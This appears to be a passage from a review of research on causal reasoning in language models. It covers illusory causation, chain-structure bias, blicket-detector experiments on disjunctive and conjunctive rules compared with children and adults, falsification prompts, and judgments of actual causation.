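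The models may also have answered a different question by giving the recovery rate among patients who took the drug, as some of Barreiro and colleagues' participants did. This would explain GPT-4o-Mini's ratings if about 75% of those patients recovered in the lists it saw. Carro and colleagues describe an example in which 80% of both groups recover, but in the list they print for it the figure is 50%. Their published data could be used to check whether a model's ratings rise with the recovery rate. The order of the patients may matter too. The printed list begins with 13 patients who all took the medicine and recovered, whereas the Batatrim experiment's first study used a random order.

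Another possibility is that the models know the right principle but fail to apply it. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), a study of clinical reasoning in language models, found that models could recognise the need for a comparison group when the question drew attention to it, but at other times treated a figure such as "40% healed" as proof that a treatment worked. The squash players who accepted a rule only after someone pointed it out made a similar mistake.

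### Is zero the only reasonable answer?

The rating scale probably pushes answers upwards. Zero is at the bottom of the scale, so any error or hesitation can only raise the rating. In *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) showed people a light that had no effect on whether a machine gave electric shocks. When the light was on half the time and shocks occurred half the time, the average rating was 43 on a scale from 0 to 100. On a scale from −100 to 100, where negative numbers meant that the light prevented shocks, the average was 17, smaller but still above zero. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may also avoid the ends of a scale.

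Even a perfect reasoner could remain unsure whether a drug works after seeing 20 patients. Suppose a doctor is 80% confident that a drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 60%, and 20% confident that it does nothing. Ten patients take the drug and ten do not, and four recover in each group. The result in the treated group is 2.25 times as likely if the drug is useless, so the odds that it works fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1. The doctor should still be 64% confident that it works. If 50 patients take it and 20 recover, the doctor's confidence should instead fall to about 6%.

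The appropriate rating also depends on what the question means. The doctor's 64% is the probability that the drug works at all. If it does work, its causal power is 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33, so the expected power after the short list is 0.64 × 0.33, or about 0.21. A rating of 64 could therefore be reasonable if the question is whether the drug works, but much too high if the question is how strong its effect is. *Causal Support* (2021) argues that people naturally think about whether a causal relationship exists rather than how strong it is.

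Earlier expectations can therefore justify some ratings above 0, but a median of about 75 across lists of up to 100 patients is harder to justify. If the models were weighing the evidence against such expectations, their ratings should fall as the lists get longer. The published data could be used to check this.

Zhu and Griffiths devised a way to measure these expectations. They showed GPT-4 results from 16 exposed and 16 unexposed fragments and asked it to estimate the strengths of the protein and of the background causes. They then used its estimates to generate new random results and asked again, repeating this 12 times in each of 100 chains. The initial data matter less with each round, and the answers drift towards GPT-4's prior expectations. These looked similar to those of people in an earlier version of the experiment, though Zhu and Griffiths could compare them only by eye. When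 the Bayesian calculation included GPT-4's expectations, its correlation with GPT-4's judgments of activating proteins was 0.86, compared with 0.85 when it treated every strength as equally likely beforehand.

Another reason to hesitate before answering 0 is that the models get no information about why only some patients took the drug. If sicker patients were more likely to take it, equal recovery rates would suggest that it helped.

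### Headlines and superstitions

Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) had already looked for the illusion in news headlines, in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* They gave the same three models 100 research abstracts about spurious correlations, which are statistical links with no plausible cause behind them, and asked them to act as journalists and write a headline for each. They counted a headline as causal if it stated or suggested that one thing affected the other, even with a "may" or "might". GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines for 35% of the abstracts and Gemini-1.5-Pro for 34%, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet wrote the fewest. All three wrote more causal headlines when the user wrongly described the finding as causal.

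*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, reports a later and larger study with 1,000 abstracts. GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines in 35.4% of cases, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. The paper compares these figures with a 22% rate of similar exaggeration in press releases written by people, but those press releases did not describe deliberately absurd correlations. One headline from the first study, "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power", counts as a direct causal claim even though it is obviously a joke. A model, like a human journalist, can write it without treating the connection as real. Causal headlines could still mislead readers when the correlation is more believable.

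The larger study also included 100 superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Each prompt included two testimonies that undermined the belief, for example by placing the bad luck before the broken mirror. The models then rated how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause. The average ratings were 57 for GPT-4o-Mini, 27 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. These ratings estimate P(effect | cause), not ΔP. People with intact mirrors have bad luck too, so a rating above 0 does not imply a belief in the superstition.

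Carro and colleagues base their conclusion about causal language partly on the contrast between these tests. The models' headlines were about as biased as human ones, and internet text contains many such headlines. The models did worse with lists of patients, which are less like their training text. Carro and colleagues expect models to pick up biases that appear in language, but not those that people learn only through experience, and they think causal illusions usually come from experience. If so, the models should not have shown the illusion with the patient lists. Either something else, such as the scale or miscounting, caused their high ratings, or models can learn the illusion from language.

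### Chains and common causes

The expectation about language comes from Keshmirian and colleagues, who used it to investigate a different bias. They asked whether the link from C to B seems stronger in a chain, A → C → B, than in a common-cause graph, A ← C → B. The probabilities for the two graphs are:

Chain: P(A) × P(C | A) × P(B | C)

Common cause: P(C) × P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The last term is the same in both, since B is independent of A once we know C. The link from C to B could differ in strength between two real systems, but the stories describe it in the same way, so changing the position of A gives no reason to change the rating.

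Keshmirian and colleagues tested this with 323 people, using stories about the economy, an alien and the criminalisation of sex work. In the economic chain, high interest rates lead to more loan defaults, which lead to more inflation. A control version mentioned only defaults and inflation. Participants rated how likely it was that more loan defaults lead to more inflation.

Ratings were about 9 points higher for chains than for common causes, and about 7 points higher than for the control. Common causes and controls received similar ratings, which contradicts both the theory that a cause seems weaker when it has several effects and the theory that a harmful cause seems stronger. The researchers suggest that people see the middle of a chain as a mechanism, which makes the link seem more dependable. However, of the three explanations, this was the only one whose predictions they had not registered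 in advance. The evidence that chains and common causes differ is also weaker than the p-value of 0.01 implies, because the Bayes factor of 0.71 means the data were slightly more probable if there was no difference.

They then gave the stories to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Luminous Supreme Control, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, and asked for only a number in reply. The table compares the differences in people's ratings with the differences in the models' ratings, averaged over all temperatures.

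| Difference in rating, in points | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain minus common cause | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Chain minus control | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Common cause minus control | No significant difference | 9.8 |

The models rated chains above common causes, but the gap was less than a third as large as it was for people. They had a stronger tendency, which people did not show, to give higher ratings whenever the story contained a third variable, wherever it stood in the graph.

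The preference for chains also depended on temperature. At zero, GPT-4 gave the same ratings for both structures, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Luminous showed little preference. The models' preferences came closest to the human one at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.9. A preference that appears only at higher temperatures can still be real, because a temperature of zero can hide small differences in the probabilities of a model's answers. Suppose a model's two leading answers for a chain are 70, with a probability of 60%, and 80, with a probability of 40%. For a common cause, the probabilities of the same answers are 70% and 30%. At a temperature of zero, the model answers 70 for both structures. At a temperature of 1, its answers average 74 for the chain and 73 for the common cause.

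However, Keshmirian and colleagues measured the effect of temperature by the distance between the two sets of answers. This distance doesn't show which set is higher, and it also increases if one set is more spread out than the other. They also compared results at 21 temperatures with the human result and reported the range that fitted best, which makes a close match less surprising.

Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people do not learn this bias only by intervening in the world, because models trained on text have a similar one. If the similarity is real, training on human text can be enough to produce the bias in a model. But people could still acquire it through experience and express it in their writing, and models could learn it from there. The models may also have acquired it in later training on human feedback, which Keshmirian and colleagues say can strengthen human biases.

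The control results suggest that the models may also give higher ratings simply because a story contains more causal statements. One could test this by adding an unrelated causal statement to the control story. If the models' ratings rose by 10 points while people's stayed the same, most of the models' apparent preference for chains over single links would be unrelated to mechanisms.

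## Discovering a hidden causal rule from evidence

The drug experiments gave people and models only one possible cause to judge. When there are several, a learner has to work out which matter and how they combine. The rule may be disjunctive, meaning any one cause is enough for the effect, or conjunctive, meaning all the causes must be present together. Language models from 2024 and early 2025 discovered disjunctive rules much more reliably than conjunctive ones. Adults show a similar bias in some experiments, and young children show much less of it. In two studies from 2026, the strongest models had little or no trouble with either rule.

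### The blicket detector

In 2000 the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. Blickets look no different from other objects, so a learner can identify them only by watching the machine.

*Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes an early experiment from a series with children aged two to four. Some children saw object A light the machine by itself and object B fail to, and then saw the two light it together twice. They said A was a blicket and B was not. Other children saw A light the machine by itself three times, and saw B fail once and then light it by itself twice. They said both were blickets. In both cases, the machine lit up all three times A was on it and two of the three times B was. A child who only counted how often each object went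 with the light would have given the same answers in both cases.

### Ruling out hypotheses

Take a machine with three objects, A, B and C, that lights up only when A and B are both on it. A learner who doesn't know this has 14 hypotheses to consider, because there are seven possible sets of blickets and two possible rules. Each test rules out the hypotheses that predicted the wrong result. If all the hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the information gained from a test, in bits, is:

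information gain = log2(hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after the test)

One bit corresponds to halving the number of hypotheses.

| Test | Result | Disjunctive hypotheses left | Conjunctive hypotheses left | Total | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 7 | 7 | 14 | – |
| A alone | Off | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.64 |
| A and B | On | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.17 |
| B alone | Off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |

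The first test rules out the four disjunctive hypotheses that include A, and the conjunctive hypothesis that A is the only blicket. The second rules out every remaining hypothesis in which B is not a blicket or the machine needs C. Four hypotheses are left. In three of them, B can light the machine by itself. In the fourth, which is correct, the machine needs both A and B. The third test rules out the other three.

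A learner who expects disjunctive rules is likely to stop after the second test and conclude that A does nothing. At that point, the probability that A is a blicket is one in four for a learner who started with all 14 hypotheses equally likely, but only one in 20 for a learner who started 90% confident that the rule was disjunctive. After the third test, both learners should be certain that A is a blicket, because no other hypothesis fits. A strong expectation can therefore mislead a learner with incomplete evidence, but it shouldn't matter once the evidence is complete.

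Learners can't know a test's result in advance, so they have to choose tests by expected information gain, which is the average gain over the possible results, weighted by how likely each result is. Before the third test, there is a 75% chance that B will light the machine, which would provide 0.42 bits, and a 25% chance that it won't, which would provide 2 bits. The expected gain is 0.81 bits. Testing A and B together again would have an expected gain of zero.

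### Why children can do better than adults

*When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compared how readily children and adults accept the two rules. In the second experiment, one group saw a machine that individual objects could light up, another saw a machine that lit up only for one particular pair, and a third had no such training.

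Everyone then saw three new objects, D, E and F, on the same machine. D alone failed to light it three times, and E alone failed once. The machine then lit up for D and F together, for all three, and for D and F again. Nobody tried F alone, so F may have been enough, or the machine may have needed D as well. Someone who has learned that this machine needs two blickets should call D a blicket. The table shows how many did so after the conjunctive training.

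| Called a blicket after conjunctive training | Children (25) | Adults (28) |
|---|---|---|
| D | 92% | 25% |
| E | 68% | 11% |
| F | 88% | 71% |

After disjunctive training, only 32% of the children and 11% of the adults called D a blicket. The children therefore changed their answers much more than the adults did to fit the machine they had seen.

Adults might have understood the word "blicket" more narrowly than children did, so Lucas and colleagues also asked both groups which objects they would use to turn the machine on. After conjunctive training, 21 of the 25 children chose more than one object, whereas 18 of the 28 adults chose a single object. The children and adults therefore had different beliefs about how the machine worked.

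The children's answers about E are less impressive. If the machine needs all the blickets at once, E can't be one, because D and F activated the machine without it. Lucas and colleagues treat E as uncertain, since it could still be a blicket if the machine needs any two. But after the conjunctive training, children were also more willing than adults to call an object a blicket when they had never seen it on the machine. This general willingness may explain some of the gap on D, but it doesn't explain why the children chose pairs to turn the machine on.

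Adults failed to apply what the training had shown about the machine to the new objects, though their answer, "F alone is enough", fits everything they saw in the test. According to *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, children also start out thinking that combinations are less likely than individual causes, but they give up this expectation more easily than adults do. The same pattern appeared with low-income children and adults in Peru, and with low-income children in the US Headstart programme.

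### A text game for language models

Researchers began giving blicket problems to language models in 2022. In a study that year by Eliza Kosoy and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could not work out the causal structure from a set of observations, according to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026).

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the detector into a text game in which the model gathers its own evidence. The game has four or eight objects, two of which are blickets. At each step the model can put one object on the detector or take one off, and it then learns whether the light is on. It has up to 32 steps and can stop earlier. Afterwards it gets a record of everything that happened and has to say whether each object is a blicket. Its answer counts as correct only if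 it is right about every object.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1, and smaller models from the QwQ and Gemma 3 families. They tried several task descriptions and several ways of prompting the models to reason. They compared the models with a program that makes random moves and an "optimal explorer", which calculates the expected information gain of every possible move and chooses the best. The optimal explorer looks only one move ahead, but it identified all the blickets every time under both rules.

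The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with conjunctive rules than with disjunctive ones. They did worst with eight objects and a conjunctive rule. The advantage for disjunctive rules appeared across models and prompts. One of those prompts described blickets as having "blicketness" inside them, wording that Lucas and colleagues had used to encourage conjunctive interpretations.

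Part of the difficulty was gathering evidence. The next table shows how far the models and benchmarks had narrowed down the hypotheses by the end of the eight-object game, from 0% (all hypotheses remain) to 100% (only one remains).

| | Disjunctive rule | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal explorer | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.6% | 87.5% |
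| GPT-4o-mini | 81.2% | 79.8% |
| Random moves | 94.4% | 87.7% |

These percentages look high because most hypotheses are easy to eliminate. GX-Chen and colleagues count 512 hypotheses for eight objects, including two in which nothing is a blicket, so GPT-4o, which eliminated 92.4% of them on average, left about 40. DeepSeek-R1 did no better than random moves under the conjunctive rule, and GPT-4o-mini did worse than random under both rules.

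GX-Chen and colleagues argue that conjunctive rules are not inherently harder than disjunctive ones, because the optimal explorer needs a similar number of moves for both. But an explorer that moved at random also made less progress under the conjunctive rule. Some of the gap could therefore come from how a learner explores rather than from a belief that disjunctive rules are more likely.

Suppose two of eight objects are blickets, and a learner tests the objects one at a time. If the rule is disjunctive, only the two blickets light the machine, which leaves one hypothesis. If the rule is conjunctive, the light never comes on, which eliminates every disjunctive hypothesis but leaves 247 of the 255 conjunctive ones. A conjunctive rule is easier to find by starting with all eight objects on the machine and removing each in turn, putting it back before removing the next. The light goes out whenever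 a blicket is missing, so eight tests identify both blickets. Under a disjunctive rule, this approach would leave 247 hypotheses.

The two problems are mirror images, but the game's setup isn't neutral between them, because each object has only a 10% chance of starting on the machine. Filling the machine takes extra moves, and a learner who begins with single objects has an advantage under the disjunctive rule. GX-Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing the models' progress with the progress made by random moves. After this correction, GPT-4o still did much better under the disjunctive rule, but the results varied so much from game to game that the evidence for the other models is weak.

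When GX-Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini at different reasoning-effort settings, the models eliminated hypotheses more slowly during exploration at higher effort under the conjunctive rule. The researchers suggest that extra reasoning may strengthen the models' existing preference for disjunctive explanations, or that the models had adapted too closely to the kinds of task used in their training.

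### Wrong answers from complete evidence

To separate reasoning from exploration, GX-Chen and colleagues gave all the models the same records to interpret. Some records came from GPT-4o's games, some from random exploration, and some from the optimal explorer, whose evidence rules out all but one hypothesis.

All the models answered conjunctive problems more accurately with evidence gathered by the optimal explorer than with evidence gathered by GPT-4o, so poor exploration was one cause of their errors. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse on conjunctive problems than on disjunctive ones, although the evidence was enough to determine the answer in both.

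GX-Chen and colleagues describe the bias as a skewed prior, meaning that the models consider disjunctive hypotheses more likely before they see any evidence. This explains why a model would stop too early or misjudge an ambiguous case. It can't by itself explain errors with complete evidence, because even a reasoner who thought the right hypothesis very unlikely would have to accept it once the evidence had ruled out all the others. In those cases, the models must also have misread the evidence or failed to check the alternative hypotheses against it.

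One of GPT-4o's written explanations contains such a misreading. The machine lit up only when objects 2 and 5 were used together. GPT-4o correctly noted that object 5 did nothing alone and that the pair lit the machine. It then falsely stated that object 2 had lit the machine by itself, and concluded that object 5 was not a blicket. Under a disjunctive rule, object 2 would have had to light the machine alone, so GPT-4o's expectation of such a rule may have affected how it read the evidence. It may instead have made an ordinary copying error. GX-Chen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such explanations.

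DeepSeek-R1 made a different error, which its explanation suggests came more from stopping its tests too early. R1 reported that it added objects until the light came on with object 7, then removed object 7 and saw the light go out. It concluded that object 7 was the only blicket. The machine actually needed both object 5 and object 7, and R1 did not report testing object 7 alone.

### Comparing the models with adults and children

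GX-Chen and colleagues then adapted the experiment by Lucas and colleagues into text. The models read a training record that suggested one rule or the other, followed by an ambiguous record with new objects. Like adults, most models tended to deny that the key object was a blicket, even after training that suggested the conjunctive rule. Four-year-olds accepted that rule when the evidence supported it.

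A second comparison used children's own exploration of a detector with three objects. The children explored about as much under either rule, but the models tried fewer combinations and stopped sooner under the disjunctive rule. GX-Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' biases influenced their exploration. However, a learner who sensibly stops when only one hypothesis is left would show the same difference. In the eight-object example, testing each object alone solves the disjunctive problem but does little to solve the conjunctive one.

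### Sampling and eliminating hypotheses

GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. They first had the model list hypotheses about which objects were blickets and what the rule was, and they removed duplicates. They gave each remaining hypothesis equal weight, then asked the model to choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. The model updated the list after new observations, and the process continued.

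Removing duplicates should help because a model with a strong bias towards disjunctive rules may generate the same few hypotheses repeatedly. Without duplicates, a conjunctive hypothesis that the model rarely generates counts as much as the one it generates most often.

When the models started with enough distinct hypotheses, they explored the eight-object game better, answered more accurately, and no longer did worse under the conjunctive rule. The bias was therefore not a fixed limit on what the models could work out, though a skewed prior may not have been the whole problem. The written list also reminds the model of alternatives and gives it something to check the record against, which could prevent misreadings. Giving a model the same list but telling it that the disjunctive hypotheses are more likely could separate the effect of the prior from these other effects of the list.

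### Letting people choose their own tests

The adults in the 2014 experiment could only watch. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether adults do better when they can choose what to test. The researchers recruited 306 adults online and gave them a machine with four objects. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that nobody would recognise the task. In each condition, half of the participants had a conjunctive rule to discover and half had a disjunctive one.

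In the first condition, 102 people tested whatever combinations they liked and stopped when they were ready. Another 102 each watched the tests and results of one of these active participants. The last 102 proposed their own tests but received the results of someone else's. Everyone then named the nexioms and chose between the two rules, which the researchers described only at that point. The table shows the results for the conjunctive rule.

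| Conjunctive rule | Named the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their own tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched someone else's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but got someone else's results | 12% | 57% |

The first two groups had the same evidence, so the quality of the tests can't explain the difference between them. Samiei and colleagues suggest that people learn more when each result answers a question they are already asking. The third group's low score fits this, but it may also reflect confusion. Even someone picking two of the four objects at random would be right about 17% of the time.

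Samiei and colleagues conclude that adults' earlier failures came from passive observation rather than a lasting inability to learn conjunctive rules. Their results only partly support this, because people who chose their own tests still did worse with conjunctive rules. When the rule was conjunctive, 67% of them got both the objects and the rule right, compared with 94% when it was disjunctive. The earlier experiment also ended with deliberately ambiguous evidence, so it measured which explanation adults preferred, while the new one measured whether they could find the right answer.

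Some of the active adults may have missed the conjunctive rule because they stopped testing once a disjunctive explanation seemed to fit, as the learner in the worked example could have done after two tests. Active adults averaged 9.6 tests under the conjunctive rule, but those who solved it averaged 11.2. If both averages describe the same 51 people, those who failed must have averaged about 6.3 tests, almost the same as the 6.4 that people averaged under the disjunctive rule.

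Six language models played the same game, each with 24 trials per rule.

| Got both the objects and the rule right | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
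| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. When it solved a conjunctive problem, it used 10.4 tests on average, slightly fewer than the adults who succeeded. GPT-5-mini came close to the adults' score, and the other models fell well short of it under the conjunctive rule. The 24 trials used six different pairs of blickets, each tested four times at a temperature of zero, so the trials are not independent.

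Samiei and colleagues nevertheless write that even strong models generally remain below "top human" performance. The "top human" group consists of six people per rule whom the researchers selected for getting the answer completely right, so its perfect accuracy is guaranteed. GPT-5 would also score 100% if only its successful trials counted. The researchers do not say how they chose the six from the 34 people who solved the conjunctive problem. These six used fewer tests than GPT-5, 8.5 on average, but the researchers may also have selected them for efficiency.

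Both studies tested a DeepSeek reasoning model with the same name, though the company may have updated it in between. The model was nearly perfect in the earlier study when given the optimal explorer's evidence, but it solved only a third of the conjunctive problems in the later study, where it had to gather its own. So its main weakness seems to be choosing tests rather than interpreting the results.

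### Trying to prove oneself wrong

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's current belief, may lead a learner to choose poor tests. Peter Wason studied this in 1960 by showing people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asking them to discover the rule they followed. People could propose other triples and learn whether each fit the rule, which was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tests only triples that fit this guess, such as 8, 10, 12, will always be told "yes" and won't learn that the guess is too narrow.

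*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a version of this task. All eleven proposed triples that fitted their current guess more often than triples that broke it. Models that tried to break their guess more often also discovered more rules. For models that reason before answering, prompts that psychologists had designed to make people consider counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

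One of these prompts, "think in opposites", tells the model to reverse some property of its previous test. Jhaveri and colleagues also tried this prompt on the blicket detector, with four or eight objects and two or three blickets. They included an exclusive-or rule as well as the two usual rules.

| Success on the blicket detector | Ordinary prompt | "Think in opposites" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 32% | 40% |
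| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 57% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 80% | 82% |

The improvement was large for Qwen3-32B and small for the last two models. The four models that answered without first reasoning showed no clear benefit, and two of them did slightly worse. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models on tests that the prompt had produced in the number game. These models then did better on the blicket detector without the prompt, though not as well as with it.

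The success rates don't necessarily show that a model could distinguish its correct guesses from its wrong ones. A model could make 45 guesses per game, and any correct guess counted as success. With four objects and three rules, there are exactly 45 combinations of a rule and a set of at least one blicket, so a model could in principle succeed by listing them all.

It is also unclear whether confirmation bias causes the disjunctive bias. Testing cases that a guess rules out is useful when the guess is too narrow, as in Wason's task. But someone who thinks that B alone lights a machine, when it needs both A and B, has a guess that is too broad. Testing B alone would refute this guess, but Jhaveri and colleagues' measure would count that test as an attempt at confirmation, because the guess predicts that the light will come on. They acknowledge that such tests can refute a guess, but follow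 Wason's measure because the rules in their number game are generally broad, unlike conjunctive rules, which are narrow.

Their own results also show that models can improve without doing more to disprove their guesses. In the number game, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41% when it reasoned before answering, but its ratio of tests that went against its guess to tests that fit it fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

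### When the rule itself changes

In the experiments so far, the right answer was always some set of blickets with one stable rule. Alderete and colleagues, all at the company Amigo AI, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could cope when this was not the case. On the standard conjunctive and disjunctive problems, the model succeeded in every game, with or without extra help.

This is the best result for a model on the detector, but the task description told Claude that the rule was either conjunctive or disjunctive. Samiei and colleagues' participants learned this only after they finished testing, and GX-Chen and colleagues told the models in their game only that blickets follow "some hidden rule". Knowing that a conjunctive rule is possible gives a learner a reason to test pairs. Testing the same model with and without this information could show how much it matters.

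Alderete and colleagues then changed the rule during the game without warning. At first the machine needed A and B together. After it had lit a few times, the rule switched so that C alone was enough in the easier version, while the harder version required C, D and E together.

The experiment compared three designs. The first gave Claude only the task description. The second added a four-stage plan in which Claude tests single objects, tests combinations, evaluates its hypotheses and verifies its answer. The third also had a monitor, a smaller model that looked for signs of trouble, such as a rule that had worked several times and then stopped working. When the monitor found one, it added a stage to the plan and told Claude to investigate. The table gives the results for the harder version, with 50 games for each design.

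| | Claude alone | With the plan | With the plan and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the rule changed | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Answered after the change, before seeing any sign of it | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Saw a sign of the change and answered correctly | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Saw a sign of the change and answered wrongly | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 68% | 90% |

Answers in the first row count as correct because the old rule still applied, while those in the second count as wrong even though they fit everything Claude had seen. Without these two rows, accuracy was 73% for Claude alone, 94% with the plan, and 95% with both the plan and the monitor. Alderete and colleagues conclude that the plan improves reasoning and the monitor keeps Claude from answering too soon. They adopted this way of dividing the games only after seeing some of the results, but then applied it to all of them.

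Claude showed some ability to revise its set of hypotheses when none of them fit, so the paper goes too far in saying that "current AI agents lack" this capacity, which its designs are meant to provide. In the easier version, Claude on its own found the new rule in 79 of the 81 games in which it saw evidence of the change, though it hadn't been told that rules could change. In the harder version, all eight of its wrong answers named all five objects. Alderete and colleagues take this to mean that Claude had noticed the change but couldn't narrow down the new set of objects.

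The designs also rely on possibilities that people thought of in advance. The researchers wrote one trigger for changing rules, another for machines that work only some of the time, and a third for machines where the order of the objects matters. Claude and its monitor could choose among these possibilities but could not add new ones, a limitation that Alderete and colleagues acknowledge. The prepared possibilities did not always help. When the right objects lit the machine only 70% of the time, the monitor often recognised the problem, but all three designs scored between 73% and 77%. When order mattered, accuracy was 20% for Claude alone and 30% with the plan and monitor, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

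### Does a shared bias have a shared cause?

GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that the models acquired their disjunctive bias from human text and from later training on human preferences. No experiment has yet tested this, and they caution that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism.

People and models may also both expect disjunctive rules because such rules are more common in the world. Lucas and colleagues give fever as an example of a disjunctive effect, since either a virus or a bacterium can cause it, and a microwave running as a conjunctive one, since it needs both power and a button press. If disjunctive effects are more common, people would learn to expect them from experience, and models could learn to expect them from accurate descriptions of the world, without copying any human error.

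*When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) considers two reasons why adults accept unusual causal rules less readily than children do. People may become less open to new ideas as their knowledge grows, or younger minds may be more flexible and exploratory. The first reason could also apply to a model that has learned a great deal from text. The second concerns how human minds and brains develop, so if it explains most of the difference between children and adults, the models' bias must have a different source.

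People and models also make different errors, which may mean that their preference for disjunctive answers has different causes. GPT-4o got conjunctive problems wrong even when the evidence ruled out every answer but the correct one. The adults in the 2014 experiment chose the more familiar of two explanations that both fitted the evidence. In Samiei and colleagues' experiment, models that misidentified the objects were usually wrong about only one of them, which was less common among people.

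GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also learned from large amounts of human text, yet they showed little or no disjunctive bias on these tasks. Human text may give a model the bias at first, but later training can evidently remove it. Some of that training may closely resemble the test. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of puzzles for training reasoning models, includes one in which the model is given a series of blicket experiments and predicts whether a new combination will light the detector. A model may also have been trained on the published blicket studies. Either kind of training could improve its score without making it less biased about causes in general.

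Changing the story while keeping the evidence the same could help to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could describe the machine as something familiar that follows a conjunctive rule, such as a safe that needs two keys. If the bias comes from expectations about the world, both people and models should accept the conjunctive rule more readily for the safe. If a model's errors come from misreading records of combinations, the new story should help it much less.

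## Judging what caused a particular outcome

Actual causation concerns what caused a particular event, such as an accident. Blicket experiments instead test whether a learner can work out what makes a machine light up in general. On questions of actual causation, language models from 2023 to early 2025 gave the same answer as most people only moderately often. Their disagreements with people are hard to interpret because people's answers depend partly on who broke a rule.

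### Would it have happened anyway?

The simplest test is a counterfactual one, called the but-for test. Under this test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it.

The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. In one story, Billy and Suzy both arrive in a room at 9 am, as their boss has told them to. A motion detector goes off if at least one person appears. It would have gone off if only one of them had arrived, so according to the test neither of them caused it. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 of 25 people said Billy caused it, while 10 said he didn't.

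A backup cause creates a similar problem. A hospital lamp may run on mains power, with a generator ready to start if the mains fails. The lamp would stay lit without the mains, but the mains is clearly what lights it.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles the backup. As Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, it has three conditions:

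1. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
2. If we change the candidate while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

The generator was actually off. If we keep it off and cut the mains, the lamp goes out, so the mains caused the light. In the other story, the detector still goes off if we remove only Billy but stays silent if we remove both people, so the cause is the two arrivals together. Billy's arrival is then part of a cause, but the definition leaves open whether that is enough to say he "caused" the detector to go off, which may be why people were divided.

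### Tests without rule-breakers

Philosophers draw cases like the lamp as neuron diagrams, in which each neuron stands for an event that can trigger or block others. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) described 25 diagrams to models in words. They asked the models whether the last event would occur and what caused that outcome.

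| Causes named, out of 25 diagrams | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

GPT-3.5 named the right causes for only one diagram. For all but two diagrams, GPT-4 correctly said whether the last event occurred, even when it named the wrong causes. In one more basic error, GPT-4 correctly worked out that event F, which would have prevented the outcome, never happened, but then concluded that F's absence had prevented the outcome.

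GPT-4 could explain its reasoning at length, while the three newer models had to answer briefly and name only the earliest causes. Vervoort and Nikolaev suggest that this may be why o3-mini did so badly.

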